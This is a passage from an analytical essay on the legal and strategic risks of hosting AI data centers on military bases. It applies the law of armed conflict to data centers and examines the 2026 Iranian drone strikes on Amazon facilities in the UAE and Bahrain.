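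*Гонка с Китаем или огонь по своим?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists further House proposals, several of which had already gone through committee. Some would require assessments of noise, lighting, supply security and dependence on parts from countries that the United States considers adversaries. Dependence on those parts is a sabotage risk because a tampered component would work as well inside a base as outside it. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, went furthest with a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land, including bases. Members also wanted to know whether the Pentagon could protect base infrastructure and keep units ready to fight while sharing resources with a huge data center.

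The Pentagon and some Republicans replied that complicated approvals could scare off companies and slow the military's use of AI while China builds up its own AI. Opponents of the new conditions said annual reports would be enough. The Army told Truthout that it had chosen its first two projects partly because they were designed not to burden local communities or utilities. It also said it would complete a detailed environmental review before signing any lease. When Antipov wrote at the end of July, the House and Senate still had to agree on a final defense bill.

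The danger of attack has received much less attention. Raw Story describes the lawmakers as mostly worried about water and energy, and neither it nor Antipov reports any member objecting that a data center could draw an attack on a base. In *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, Nieberg (2026) found that one parcel under consideration at Fort Hood was within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several at Fort Bragg were within half a mile of civilian housing. The article notes that data centers have become targets in war, but does not discuss what that would mean for the neighbors.

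A data center would probably increase the risk to people nearby more at some bases than at others. Fort Bragg is home to the 82nd Airborne Division and must already be on the target list of any state planning a war with the United States, so a data center there would add little to the danger for residents and would itself be exposed to some of the base's risk. At a remote depot or a desert test range, the data center could easily be the most valuable target for miles, and the people who work and live nearby would face a new risk.

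Clear Space Force Station, one of the three Alaskan sites, is a special case because its radar detects incoming ballistic missiles. Damage to that radar could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. An enemy would therefore have good reason to avoid attacking a data center beside it, but if a drone aimed at the servers hit the radar by mistake, the consequences could be far worse than losing the servers.

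## The law on attacking data centers

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a data center is a lawful target depends much more on what its servers do than on whether it is inside a military base. Even a data center in an office park can be a lawful target. Critics of co-location argue that placing a civilian data center on a base makes it a lawful target, but it can remain a civilian object there.

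These rules govern how states fight and bind the aggressor and the victim equally. They do not determine whether a strike gives a country the right to use force in self-defense, which was the issue in *Oil Platforms*.

### The test in Article 52(2)

The main rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. An army may attack only military objectives, and every other object is civilian. In the treaty text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, an object must meet both conditions in Article 52(2) to be a military objective.

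1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an "effective contribution to military action."
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, even partly, offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, explains the terms in the first condition. Nature is what an object inherently is, so a warplane qualifies by nature and a civilian building never does. Location covers places of military importance, such as a bridge whose collapse would cut off enemy supplies. Use is what the armed forces do with an object now, and purpose is what they intend to do with it later. The purpose test is easy to abuse, because almost any data center could run military software. An attacker therefore needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the site militarily, not just evidence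 that it could.

A data center's use and purpose usually decide whether it is a military objective. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt's Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes, counts storing military intelligence, planning operations and running military AI as effective contributions to military action. Storing personnel records for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers would not count. A company's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough either, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces.

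The second condition requires a concrete military gain, not a political, economic or psychological one. That gain is judged at the time of the attack, so a building can become a military objective and later stop being one. The Intercept cited an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, answered that past training does not settle whether the site is a lawful target. If the site were still training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects, an enemy might lawfully attack it.

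### Which states the rule binds, and how the American reading differs

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The Protocol's definition of a military objective still binds those three states as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual uses the same definition, as Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* notes.

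The Manual interprets that definition broadly, to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability." These can include industries whose earnings pay for the war. Schmitt and most states reject this reading because nearly every productive business in a country at war could qualify. Even defenders of the American position say that the object must have a discernible causal link to military action, and that adding to the enemy's general wealth is not enough.

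The dispute could matter for a large commercial data center with no military customers. Most lawyers would call it civilian no matter how much tax it paid, but an enemy could adopt the American reading and argue that the AI industry sustains the American war effort. The United States has about 45 percent of the world's data centers, according to a count in Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, so it has more to lose from a broad definition than any other country.

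### When the attacker is unsure

Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, home or school, is not contributing to military action. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) applies the same presumption to data centers. Under the US Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must also presume civilian status, but they may attack despite some doubt. The practical question, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, is therefore how much doubt makes an attack unlawful. For Klonowska and Schmitt, the answer depends on the value of the target, the chance of success, the degree of doubt and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

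Doubt about what a data center is being used for is normal, because cloud companies move work between buildings. Buzatu points out that outsiders cannot easily tell what a site is processing at any given moment. Sometimes the company cannot tell either. An attacker may then rely on visible clues, such as a base fence. The attacker could also argue that a building on a base is not "normally dedicated to civilian purposes," so the presumption never applied. The treaty does not settle whether that argument is valid.

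### Four kinds of site

The table shows how the test applies to data centers on and off a military base, with and without military workloads (computing jobs for the armed forces).

| Site | What lawyers mostly agree on | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| On base, military workloads | A military objective by use | Whether harm to civilian servers in the same building counts |
| On base, commercial customers only | Military neighbors alone are not a military contribution | Whether a secure military location can be enough, and how to treat civilian buildings on a base |
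| Off base, military workloads | A military objective by use, even if most customers are civilian | Whether anyone can lawfully bomb a shared building |
| Off base, no military workloads | A civilian object | Whether economic value to the war effort changes that |

**On base with military workloads.** A building that processes targeting data for the Army is a military objective wherever it stands. How much of the site becomes an objective depends on whether the Army's computing is kept separate. At Fort Bliss, the Army plans to take part of the computing and let the company sell the rest. If the Army had its own hall, only that hall would be a military objective, just as Schmitt says only the tanks holding military fuel are objectives at a shared fuel depot. If the Army shared a hall with other customers, most lawyers would treat the entire hall as an objective. Schmitt holds the minority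 view that the rest of a building stays civilian if an attacker can identify and hit only the military part, but few missiles could hit only the Army's servers in a shared hall.

Being inside a base is probably not enough to make a data center with only commercial customers a military objective. The word "location" in Article 52(2) covers ground that matters to the fighting, and a server hall does not help an army just by being near its barracks. Schmitt says that calling a group of structures a "compound" or a "facility" has no legal effect, because an attacker must judge each structure separately. Moffet and Travers seem to disagree when they write that a data center may qualify because a secure military area encloses it, but the site in their example also has a military use, since it is placed close to the forces to process their data quickly.

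Even if the data center is civilian, an enemy may lawfully attack the barracks or runway next door and damage the data center incidentally, provided that the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Lawyers disagree about how to count civilian buildings when the target is an entire base. If the data center's power plant has to supply the base during an outage, the plant could also qualify as a military objective, by purpose before the outage and by use during it. An enemy could then lawfully attack the plant and shut down the commercial servers.

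Moving the Army's computing work off base to an industrial park does not change its legal character. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a data center supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main cloud program, is a lawful target. The share of civilian customers does not affect whether the building is a military objective. Lawyers often call a building with both civilian and military users "dual-use", but the law has no separate category for such buildings, and one that meets the test for a military objective is treated as a military objective.

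Moffet and Travers object that an attack on a shared building may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This objection probably works better as an argument about proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. A missile aimed at a building the military uses is aimed at a specific military objective, even if it causes far too much other damage.

A data center that is off base and runs no military workloads is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. To justify striking it, an attacker would have to rely on the American "war-sustaining" argument or claim that the enemy was about to use the site for military purposes. A public list of the company's other government contracts would not prove such plans.

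### Legal opinions on the 2026 strikes

Iran said that it struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf because they supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. According to the Just Security analysis, no public evidence showed whether any armed force was using those buildings. If no armed force was using them or almost certain to use them, the strikes were unlawful. Iranian state television weakened Iran's legal case by describing the strikes as a way "to identify the role of these centres," because an attacker has to verify a target before hitting it.

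Klonowska and Schmitt give no final verdict because they lack the facts about military use and civilian harm. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. A few days after those strikes, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, but Moffet and Travers say they know too little to judge that bombing. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, cites reports that one of the Tehran sites had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Such a link would support the attackers' case only if the site was being used for military work.

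Neither side could easily justify its strikes as reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that this ban is customary law, but even where the ban doesn't apply, the wronged state must first demand that the enemy stop, try other remedies and give a warning. It can then retaliate only against the state responsible, so Iran could not lawfully punish the United Arab Emirates for American conduct.

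Schmitt applied the same test to Ukrainian strikes on warehouses belonging to Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied drone parts. If so, they were military objectives, but Ukraine needed evidence for each warehouse. Storing electronics that the Russian military might buy one day would not have made a warehouse a military objective. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud company with dozens of data centers, only one of which serves an army.

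### Harm to hospitals, banks and other users

An attack that passes the test in Article 52(2) must also be proportionate to be lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, because civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things.

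An army would have to work through several legal steps before launching a missile at a data center that serves both an enemy air force and a city's hospitals.

1. It does everything feasible to verify that the air force uses this building.
2. It estimates what the air force would lose, including whether it could carry on from another site.
3. It estimates the foreseeable harm to civilians, inside the building and elsewhere.
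4. It looks for another weapon, time or target that would achieve the same result with less harm. A cyberattack on the air force's servers might be one.
5. It warns civilians if circumstances permit, and cancels the attack if the expected harm becomes excessive.

Sources disagree on how backups affect the second step. Klonowska and Schmitt say that destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, so it justifies less harm to civilians. UNIDIR says that an attacker should ignore backups when assessing the advantage.

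Lawyers agree that deaths count, but disagree about many of the harms that a data center outage would cause.

| Expected harm | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Workers killed or injured in the building | Yes |
| Damage to nearby civilian buildings | Yes |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses critical services | Yes, if the attacker could foresee it |
| Civilian servers destroyed in the same building | No, according to the United States and Israel; yes, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) |
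| Civilian data lost for good | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object |
| Systems elsewhere that stop working but suffer no damage | Unsettled |
| Customers who cannot use their bank for a while | No, unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger |

These rules protect shared data centers unevenly. A hospital's records may protect the building that holds them, but an attacker has to consider only the harm it can foresee, and companies seldom publish which customers use which building. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to publicize the civilian work their facilities do and the harm an attack would cause. This conflicts with the secrecy that cloud companies rely on for security.

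A cluster that only trains AI models has less protection from proportionality, because few people outside it would suffer if it shut down. An isolated campus on a remote military base has even less, because destroying it could bring a large military advantage and would put almost nobody but its own staff at risk.

The US Manual generally treats civilians who work in military facilities as protected, Defence Online (2016) reported, and that would include civilian staff at a data center on a military site. They would lose protection only while directly taking part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about where that begins. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might claim that an engineer refining a model that picks out military targets is doing so.

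The duty to take precautions also weakens a tripwire, because it gives a law-abiding attacker a reason to strike when few people are at work and few would die. Schmitt suggests that Ukraine may have hit the Wildberries warehouses in the early morning for that reason.

### The defender's duties

Governments also have duties toward civilians on their own side. Article 58 requires the parties to a conflict, "to the maximum extent feasible," to do three things:

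- try to remove civilians and civilian objects under their control from the vicinity of military objectives
- avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas
- take other necessary precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects from the dangers of military operations.

The United States is not bound by the treaty, but Rule 22 of the ICRC's study of customary law contains a similar duty, and the US Manual also covers such precautions.

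Whether co-location conflicts with Article 58 depends on whose computing moves. Moving the Army's workloads from a shared city building to a remote base fits the article well, because it takes a military objective away from civilians. Moving a purely commercial data center onto a base conflicts with the article, because it brings a civilian object and its workers close to military objectives. Selling the Army's spare capacity to businesses has the same drawback, since those customers come to depend on a lawful target.

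Governments have considerable discretion in deciding what is "feasible". When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasibility depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time, in a statement reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Klonowska and Schmitt add that a government may consider the success of its military operations. A commander who needs computing close to the front can argue strongly that separation isn't practicable. That argument is weaker for a commercial data center on a base in Georgia or California, because it could usually be built elsewhere. Rent and faster permits are poor reasons for putting civilians near a target, but backup power for the base is a better one.

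Article 58 addresses parties to a conflict, so a peacetime lease does not clearly violate it. But nobody can move a data center once a war starts, so a government that waits until then to consider Article 58 will have few feasible options.

The Protocol has a separate rule, Article 56, for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It requires governments to try not to place military objectives near them, and generally forbids attacks on nearby military objectives if the attacks could release radiation or floodwater and kill many civilians. The ban has exceptions, and states outside the Protocol have only a weaker customary duty to take particular care. A military data center beside a nuclear plant could still have more legal protection than one beside a barracks, although the government that put it there would have gone against the same article.

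### Why co-location is not a human shield

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence of civilians to protect military objectives from attack. Co-location as a tripwire also puts civilian and military things together and may discourage an attack, but it uses the state's armed forces to protect a civilian building. It relies on the attacker's fear of retaliation rather than its reluctance to kill civilians.

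A commercial server hall on a military base is not a human shield, even if its location is unwise. The ban on human shields covers people, not buildings. It also applies only to attempts to shield something, whereas the US leases are meant to provide revenue, electricity and computing.

The comparison works better for military computing in a shared commercial cloud. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share servers with hospitals and schools are using civilians as a "digital shield." An army would probably not violate Article 51(7) by choosing the cloud for its speed, but it would come much closer if it chose the cloud because an enemy would hesitate to cut off a hospital.

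A government could also break the law by deliberately keeping civilian technicians in a military data center to deter an attack, because this would use them as human shields. The rule on shields does not prohibit stationing soldiers beside the servers for the same purpose. An enemy would still have to count the technicians in its proportionality assessment, because one side's violation does not release the other from its duties.

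### Advice to separate military and civilian computing

The ICRC has advised states to keep military computer networks separate from civilian ones where they can, based on the duty in Rule 22 to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also recommends separating, compartmentalizing or otherwise shielding civilian data and systems.

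The Just Security analysis describes three ways to do this. An army can avoid shared data centers, as South Korea did when it built a dedicated one for defense documents and plans. North Korea's 2017 attack on that center did not affect civilian services. An army that needs a commercial provider can use physically separate buildings or modules, such as the portable data centers that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If that isn't feasible either, it can at least avoid sharing a building with health records, banking and other critical services.

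An army may buy the same commercial cloud service as other customers, and many cloud companies separate customers only by software, such as access controls and virtual partitions. These controls may keep a bank's employees out of military files, but they do not protect the bank's servers from a missile. Hickey and colleagues suggest labeling military workloads or routing them through different equipment, but concede that many companies cannot currently separate them fully.

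Lawyers disagree about whether states must separate military and civilian data centers. Moffet and Travers say that states have a duty to separate them physically, and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. Buzatu asks for separation as far as feasible, and for strict compartments where it is not. UNIDIR leaves the question open. Buzatu's position seems closest to Article 58, which imposes all its duties only as far as feasible.

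The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a computer-readable marker that would identify the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organizations as a red cross identifies an ambulance. The emblem could help an attacker avoid protected systems in a cyber operation, but it would not solve the problem of hospital and military data being stored in the same building.

### Lawful targets and likely targets

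Whether a data center is a lawful target does not determine how likely it is to be attacked. Microsoft says that its data centers in Des Moines and northern Virginia include regions reserved for the Pentagon. By Kalpouzos's reasoning, an enemy at war with the United States could lawfully attack the buildings that house these regions, but they are far out of range of the drones that Iran used in the Gulf. Iran hit Amazon sites there that had no publicly known military use.

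The law permits attacks on military objectives and, with one limited exception, leaves the choice among them to the attacker. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attacker that followed this rule would choose a dedicated military data center on a remote base over a shared one in a city. This would spare the city but undermine a government's attempt to protect its servers by placing them on the base.

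Many attackers do not follow the rules so closely. Grif, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, sees a pattern of governments treating essential infrastructure as a target once they can assert a military reason. Placing a data center on a base makes such a reason easier to assert, even when the law requires more. So co-location can lower L, the legal and political penalty in the first section's inequality, without changing the building's legal status.

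That example assumed that moving onto a base would raise V, the value of destroying the site, from 10 to 14 and cut L from 5 to 1. Both changes are more plausible if the data center takes on military work. If it keeps only commercial customers, V might stay at 10, and L might fall only to 3 because some governments reject the attacker's excuse. With p at 0.5 and R at 20, the expected cost is then 0.5 × 20 + 3 = 13. The attacker's expected net loss rises from 1 before the move to 3 after it, so the move improves deterrence slightly. But if the attacker suspects secret military work and raises its estimate of V above 13, it expects to gain by attacking.

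## Amazon's data centers in the Gulf: a hoped-for security guarantee under attack

The Amazon data centers that Iran struck in 2026 were American-owned but not on American bases. Gulf governments had hoped that Washington would protect a region where American technology companies had so much at stake. The strikes therefore test whether commercial ties to a powerful state deter an attack, which is a weaker version of the idea than placing data centers on military bases.

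### The bet on American protection

In late February 2026, as American forces gathered near Iran, Semafor reported that Gulf states were counting on AI for their security as well as their economies. They were betting that the United States would back them against their enemies if they became critical partners of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies."

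Joseph Farsakh of CSIS estimates that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written just before the war, argued that compute would bind Washington to the Gulf much as oil had. It also warned that data centers would be as vulnerable to attack as oil sites. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil processing plants disrupted nearly half of the country's production.

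Such a tie works as a tripwire only if an attack would do the United States harm that it could not ignore. Amazon's sites were a poor example because they seem to have served mostly banks, shops and companies in the region, and few Americans would have noticed the outages. Losing a huge cluster that trained leading American models would hurt the United States much more.

Washington had not promised to defend the data centers either. In an October 2025 essay in War on the Rocks, Kody McKinley likened data centers to military bases but also wrote that the AI deals "are not treaties." Most of the obligations McKinley describes fall on the host. For example, Microsoft's purchase of a $1.5 billion stake in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024 gave Microsoft a board seat and pushed G42 to unwind its ties with the Chinese company Huawei. Terms like these give Washington influence over the host without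 obliging it to defend the host.

Semafor called the idea of AI as protection untested. It noted that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had also obtained U.S. security agreements in 2025, though Qatar's was non-binding. It added that both agreements arguably owed more to old-fashioned lobbying than to investment pledges.

### The strikes of March 1 and the damage

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries, including the UAE and Bahrain. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE.

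Accounts of the damage to a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, vary slightly. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged it the same morning. Just Security says only that the damage came soon after the strikes in the UAE. Amazon described a drone strike close to the building.

The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other parts of the world.

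Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers designed to fail independently. A customer who keeps copies of data in two zones should still have one if either zone fails. But in April, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), an attack or its effects disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the entire region went offline. On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage had exceeded what its backup design could withstand. It also stopped trying to recover data held only in one of the three UAE zones, and was still working on the other two. Amazon promised that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

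In a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon said that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Backups reduce V, the value to an enemy of destroying the site, because a bank that keeps a second copy of its records abroad can reopen there. They would reduce V less for a cluster that trains AI models. A developer can copy a model to another continent in advance, but most of the site's value is in its chips, which can't be backed up.

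### Iran's stated reasons and its two lists

Iranian media first described the strikes as an attempt to find out how the data centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that Fars, an Iranian news agency, said this specifically about the Bahrain site. But the evidence of a deliberate attack is weakest for Bahrain. Just Security could not tell whether the drone had narrowly missed the data center or had hit another target nearby. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the sites in the UAE, because its other strikes had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran may have claimed an accident in Bahrain as a success.

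Iran later issued two easily confused lists of targets. One was a list of places, which the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the March strikes. Tasnim called them legitimate targets, and they included the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies. Farsakh describes what is probably the same list as covering 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel.

The other was a list of 18 companies that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the strikes, threatened on March 31, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* reported that the list included Apple, Tesla and G42 as well as the large cloud companies.

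Two days later the Guards said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. MEA Tech Watch identified the site as a building of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecommunications operator, that also housed Amazon equipment. This time the Guards called their targets "espionage" firms and described the strike as retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

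In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant being built at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or Western media. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a successful strike would have destroyed little that still worked. The claim suggests that Amazon had become a useful symbol for Iran.

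### What ran on the servers

Farsakh writes that the Amazon infrastructure that hosted Gulf banking and civil services was also processing targeting data for American military operations, but gives no source. In their Just Security analysis, Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence of military use. Because the sites were off base, American rules would have required special authorization to keep US government data there, and Klonowska and Schmitt knew of none.

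The rules make military use less likely but don't rule it out. They restrict where contractors store data, but an army may want a data center close to the fighting to run AI software with less delay. Klonowska and Schmitt think running AI software would have been a more likely use of the Gulf sites than storage. The American rules also would not have stopped Emirati, Bahraini or other forces from becoming customers.

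Farsakh could be right about Amazon's cloud as a whole but wrong about these buildings. RUSI notes that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the US military. Kahn reports that the military also uses Amazon's cloud to run Claude for some intelligence work. The United States has acknowledged using both Claude and Maven in the war, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. None of this shows that Claude or Maven ran in the UAE or Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any American military computing. On the public evidence, Just Security's doubts are more convincing than Farsakh's assertion.

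Iran was probably guessing too. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites.

### Whether suspicion was enough

Iran believed, or at least found it easy to claim, that Amazon's data centers were military sites even though they weren't on bases. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon gave Iran a pretext for attacking any of the company's buildings within range. In the first section's example, similar suspicion of military use strengthened the case for co-location.

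But suspicion of military work may not have been the main reason for the strikes. RUSI offers three possible motives. First, Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market. Second, it may have hoped to disrupt military computing or learn something about it. Third, it may have wanted ordinary people to feel the effects of the war by cutting off their banks and apps. Only the second aim depends on a military connection, and RUSI thinks Iran would have had low confidence of achieving it.

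Iran's other targets support this doubt. Its attacks on ports, energy sites and aviation networks suggest that a target did not need secret military servers to be worth hitting. Of the companies on the March 31 list, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but Apple and Tesla do not, and G42 is Emirati. The list looks more like a threat to American business and its partners than a list of military suppliers. RUSI adds that Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba also operate in the Gulf, but that hitting an American company let Iran hurt the American economy as well. American ownership therefore seems to have raised V, as it may have done for the Flex plant in Ukraine.

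Farsakh compares the UAE, which had made peace with Israel and worked closely with Israeli intelligence services, with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which kept more distance. Iran attacked those three less fiercely, and Farsakh concludes that alignment made the Gulf more vulnerable. The comparison is weak evidence about data centers, though, because Saudi Arabia and Qatar had also invested heavily in American technology. At most, it shows the effect of close ties with Israel.

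### An attack within a war

The United States does not appear to have retaliated specifically for the attack on Amazon. American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones hit, and continued afterward. The bombing of at least two data centers in Tehran a few days later could have been a response in kind, but no public American statement seems to connect the two. By contrast, after the missile strike on the *Sea Isle City* in 1987, President Reagan ordered a specific reprisal and told Congress what had provoked it.

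That severely limits what we can learn about deterrence from the strikes, because a tripwire deters an attacker with the threat of war, and this war had started the day before. In the first section's example, an attacker that hit a data center off base had an expected loss of 11, of which 6 came from retaliation. If the defender is already bombing the attacker as hard as it intends to, that 6 shrinks to nearly zero, and an attack worth 10 brings a net gain of almost 5. An enemy in Iran's position could therefore attack a site that it would have left alone in peacetime.

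Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and RUSI calls the March strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The years without an attack are equally consistent with the American connection having deterred Iran and with Iran having had no reason to bomb a data center until the war.

Iran also fired at American military facilities in the same opening wave, and during the war it targeted Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops. Soldiers did not deter Iran from attacking their own bases, so they would hardly have deterred it from attacking Amazon's servers had they been next door. At best, the bases' air defenses might have stopped more of the drones.

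The insurance argument also wrongly assumed that Iran would start the war. A tripwire is meant for a protector that will fight only if an enemy attacks. In 2026 the United States attacked first, and Farsakh says it did not meaningfully consult the Gulf governments. Their ties to the United States could not deter a war that Washington had chosen, and gave Iran a reason to draw them into it.

### Stargate UAE and the air base next door

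Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center under construction for OpenAI and other American companies, is the Gulf site that most resembles co-location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the data center, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

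Iran seems to have threatened the complex without striking it, but this is weak evidence that the neighboring base protects it. The first 200 megawatts of a planned gigawatt were only due by the end of 2026, so there was much less to destroy in the spring than there will be later. Iran also published the map, which suggests that the nearby troops did not deter it from naming the site as a target.

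Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the rest. It had planned to build the whole campus on one ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi, but four of the six said it would now probably spread the data centers around the country. Officials were considering putting some underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They were also adding interceptors and jammers to the design. The first phase was expected to go ahead near the base, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

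These changes rely on deterrence by denial. Dispersal lowers V for each site. Suppose an attacker already at war faces only the legal and political penalty of 5, and the entire campus is worth 10 to destroy. Splitting the campus into four equal sites makes each worth 2.5, which is less than the penalty for striking it. Dispersal fails if the attacker can hit all four sites and incur the penalty only once. It also requires buying air defenses for four sites.

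None of the reported changes depends on having American troops nearby. Moving military data into mountains would also separate it from commercial data, as the ICRC advises, so the UAE seems to be moving away from entanglement.

### Threats aimed at Washington

By October 2026 the heaviest fighting had paused, and US-Iran talks were making little progress. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region if intense fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). A senior Guards official then said Iran could target seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz.

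According to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables and would try to prevent repairs. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, so an attack might have little effect on the rest of the world. Gulf data centers would be more exposed, although traffic could also travel over land. A military base can do little about this threat, because an enemy can make a data center much less useful by cutting the cables at sea.

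Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, interpreted these threats as an effort to make Gulf governments and company executives fear for their investments, so that they would press President Trump to avoid another war. This reverses the insurance argument, in which Gulf states hoped that American data centers would deter Iran from attacking them. If Vatanka is right, Iran is using the data centers to deter Washington, and each new one gives it something else to threaten. Gulf governments might still welcome the result, since avoiding a war would also protect their buildings.

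The threats also raise the companies' costs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites the rising cost of insuring data centers in the region, and says that customers may want assurances against another disruption that neither Amazon nor its competitors can reasonably give. Gulf states had hoped American protection would remove this risk, but the higher premiums suggest that insurers do not expect that protection to be enough.

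### The case for building in the Gulf anyway

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to scare investors away because the war did not change the Gulf's three main advantages. Its state investment funds can spend $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt of compute and wait decades for a return, its energy is cheap, and it is close to large markets. A signal takes roughly 25–40 milliseconds to travel from South Asia to the Gulf and back, compared with 150–200 for the American East Coast, which matters when people expect an AI model to answer immediately.

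Investors' behavior mostly supports Soliman. Brookfield, a large investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Experts told a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*), and in July Alhurra still saw no sign of a large-scale retreat. All of this came before Amazon admitted that it could not recover its Bahrain data and before Reuters reported the UAE's new plans. Under those plans, the UAE would change where and how it builds but would not abandon the project.

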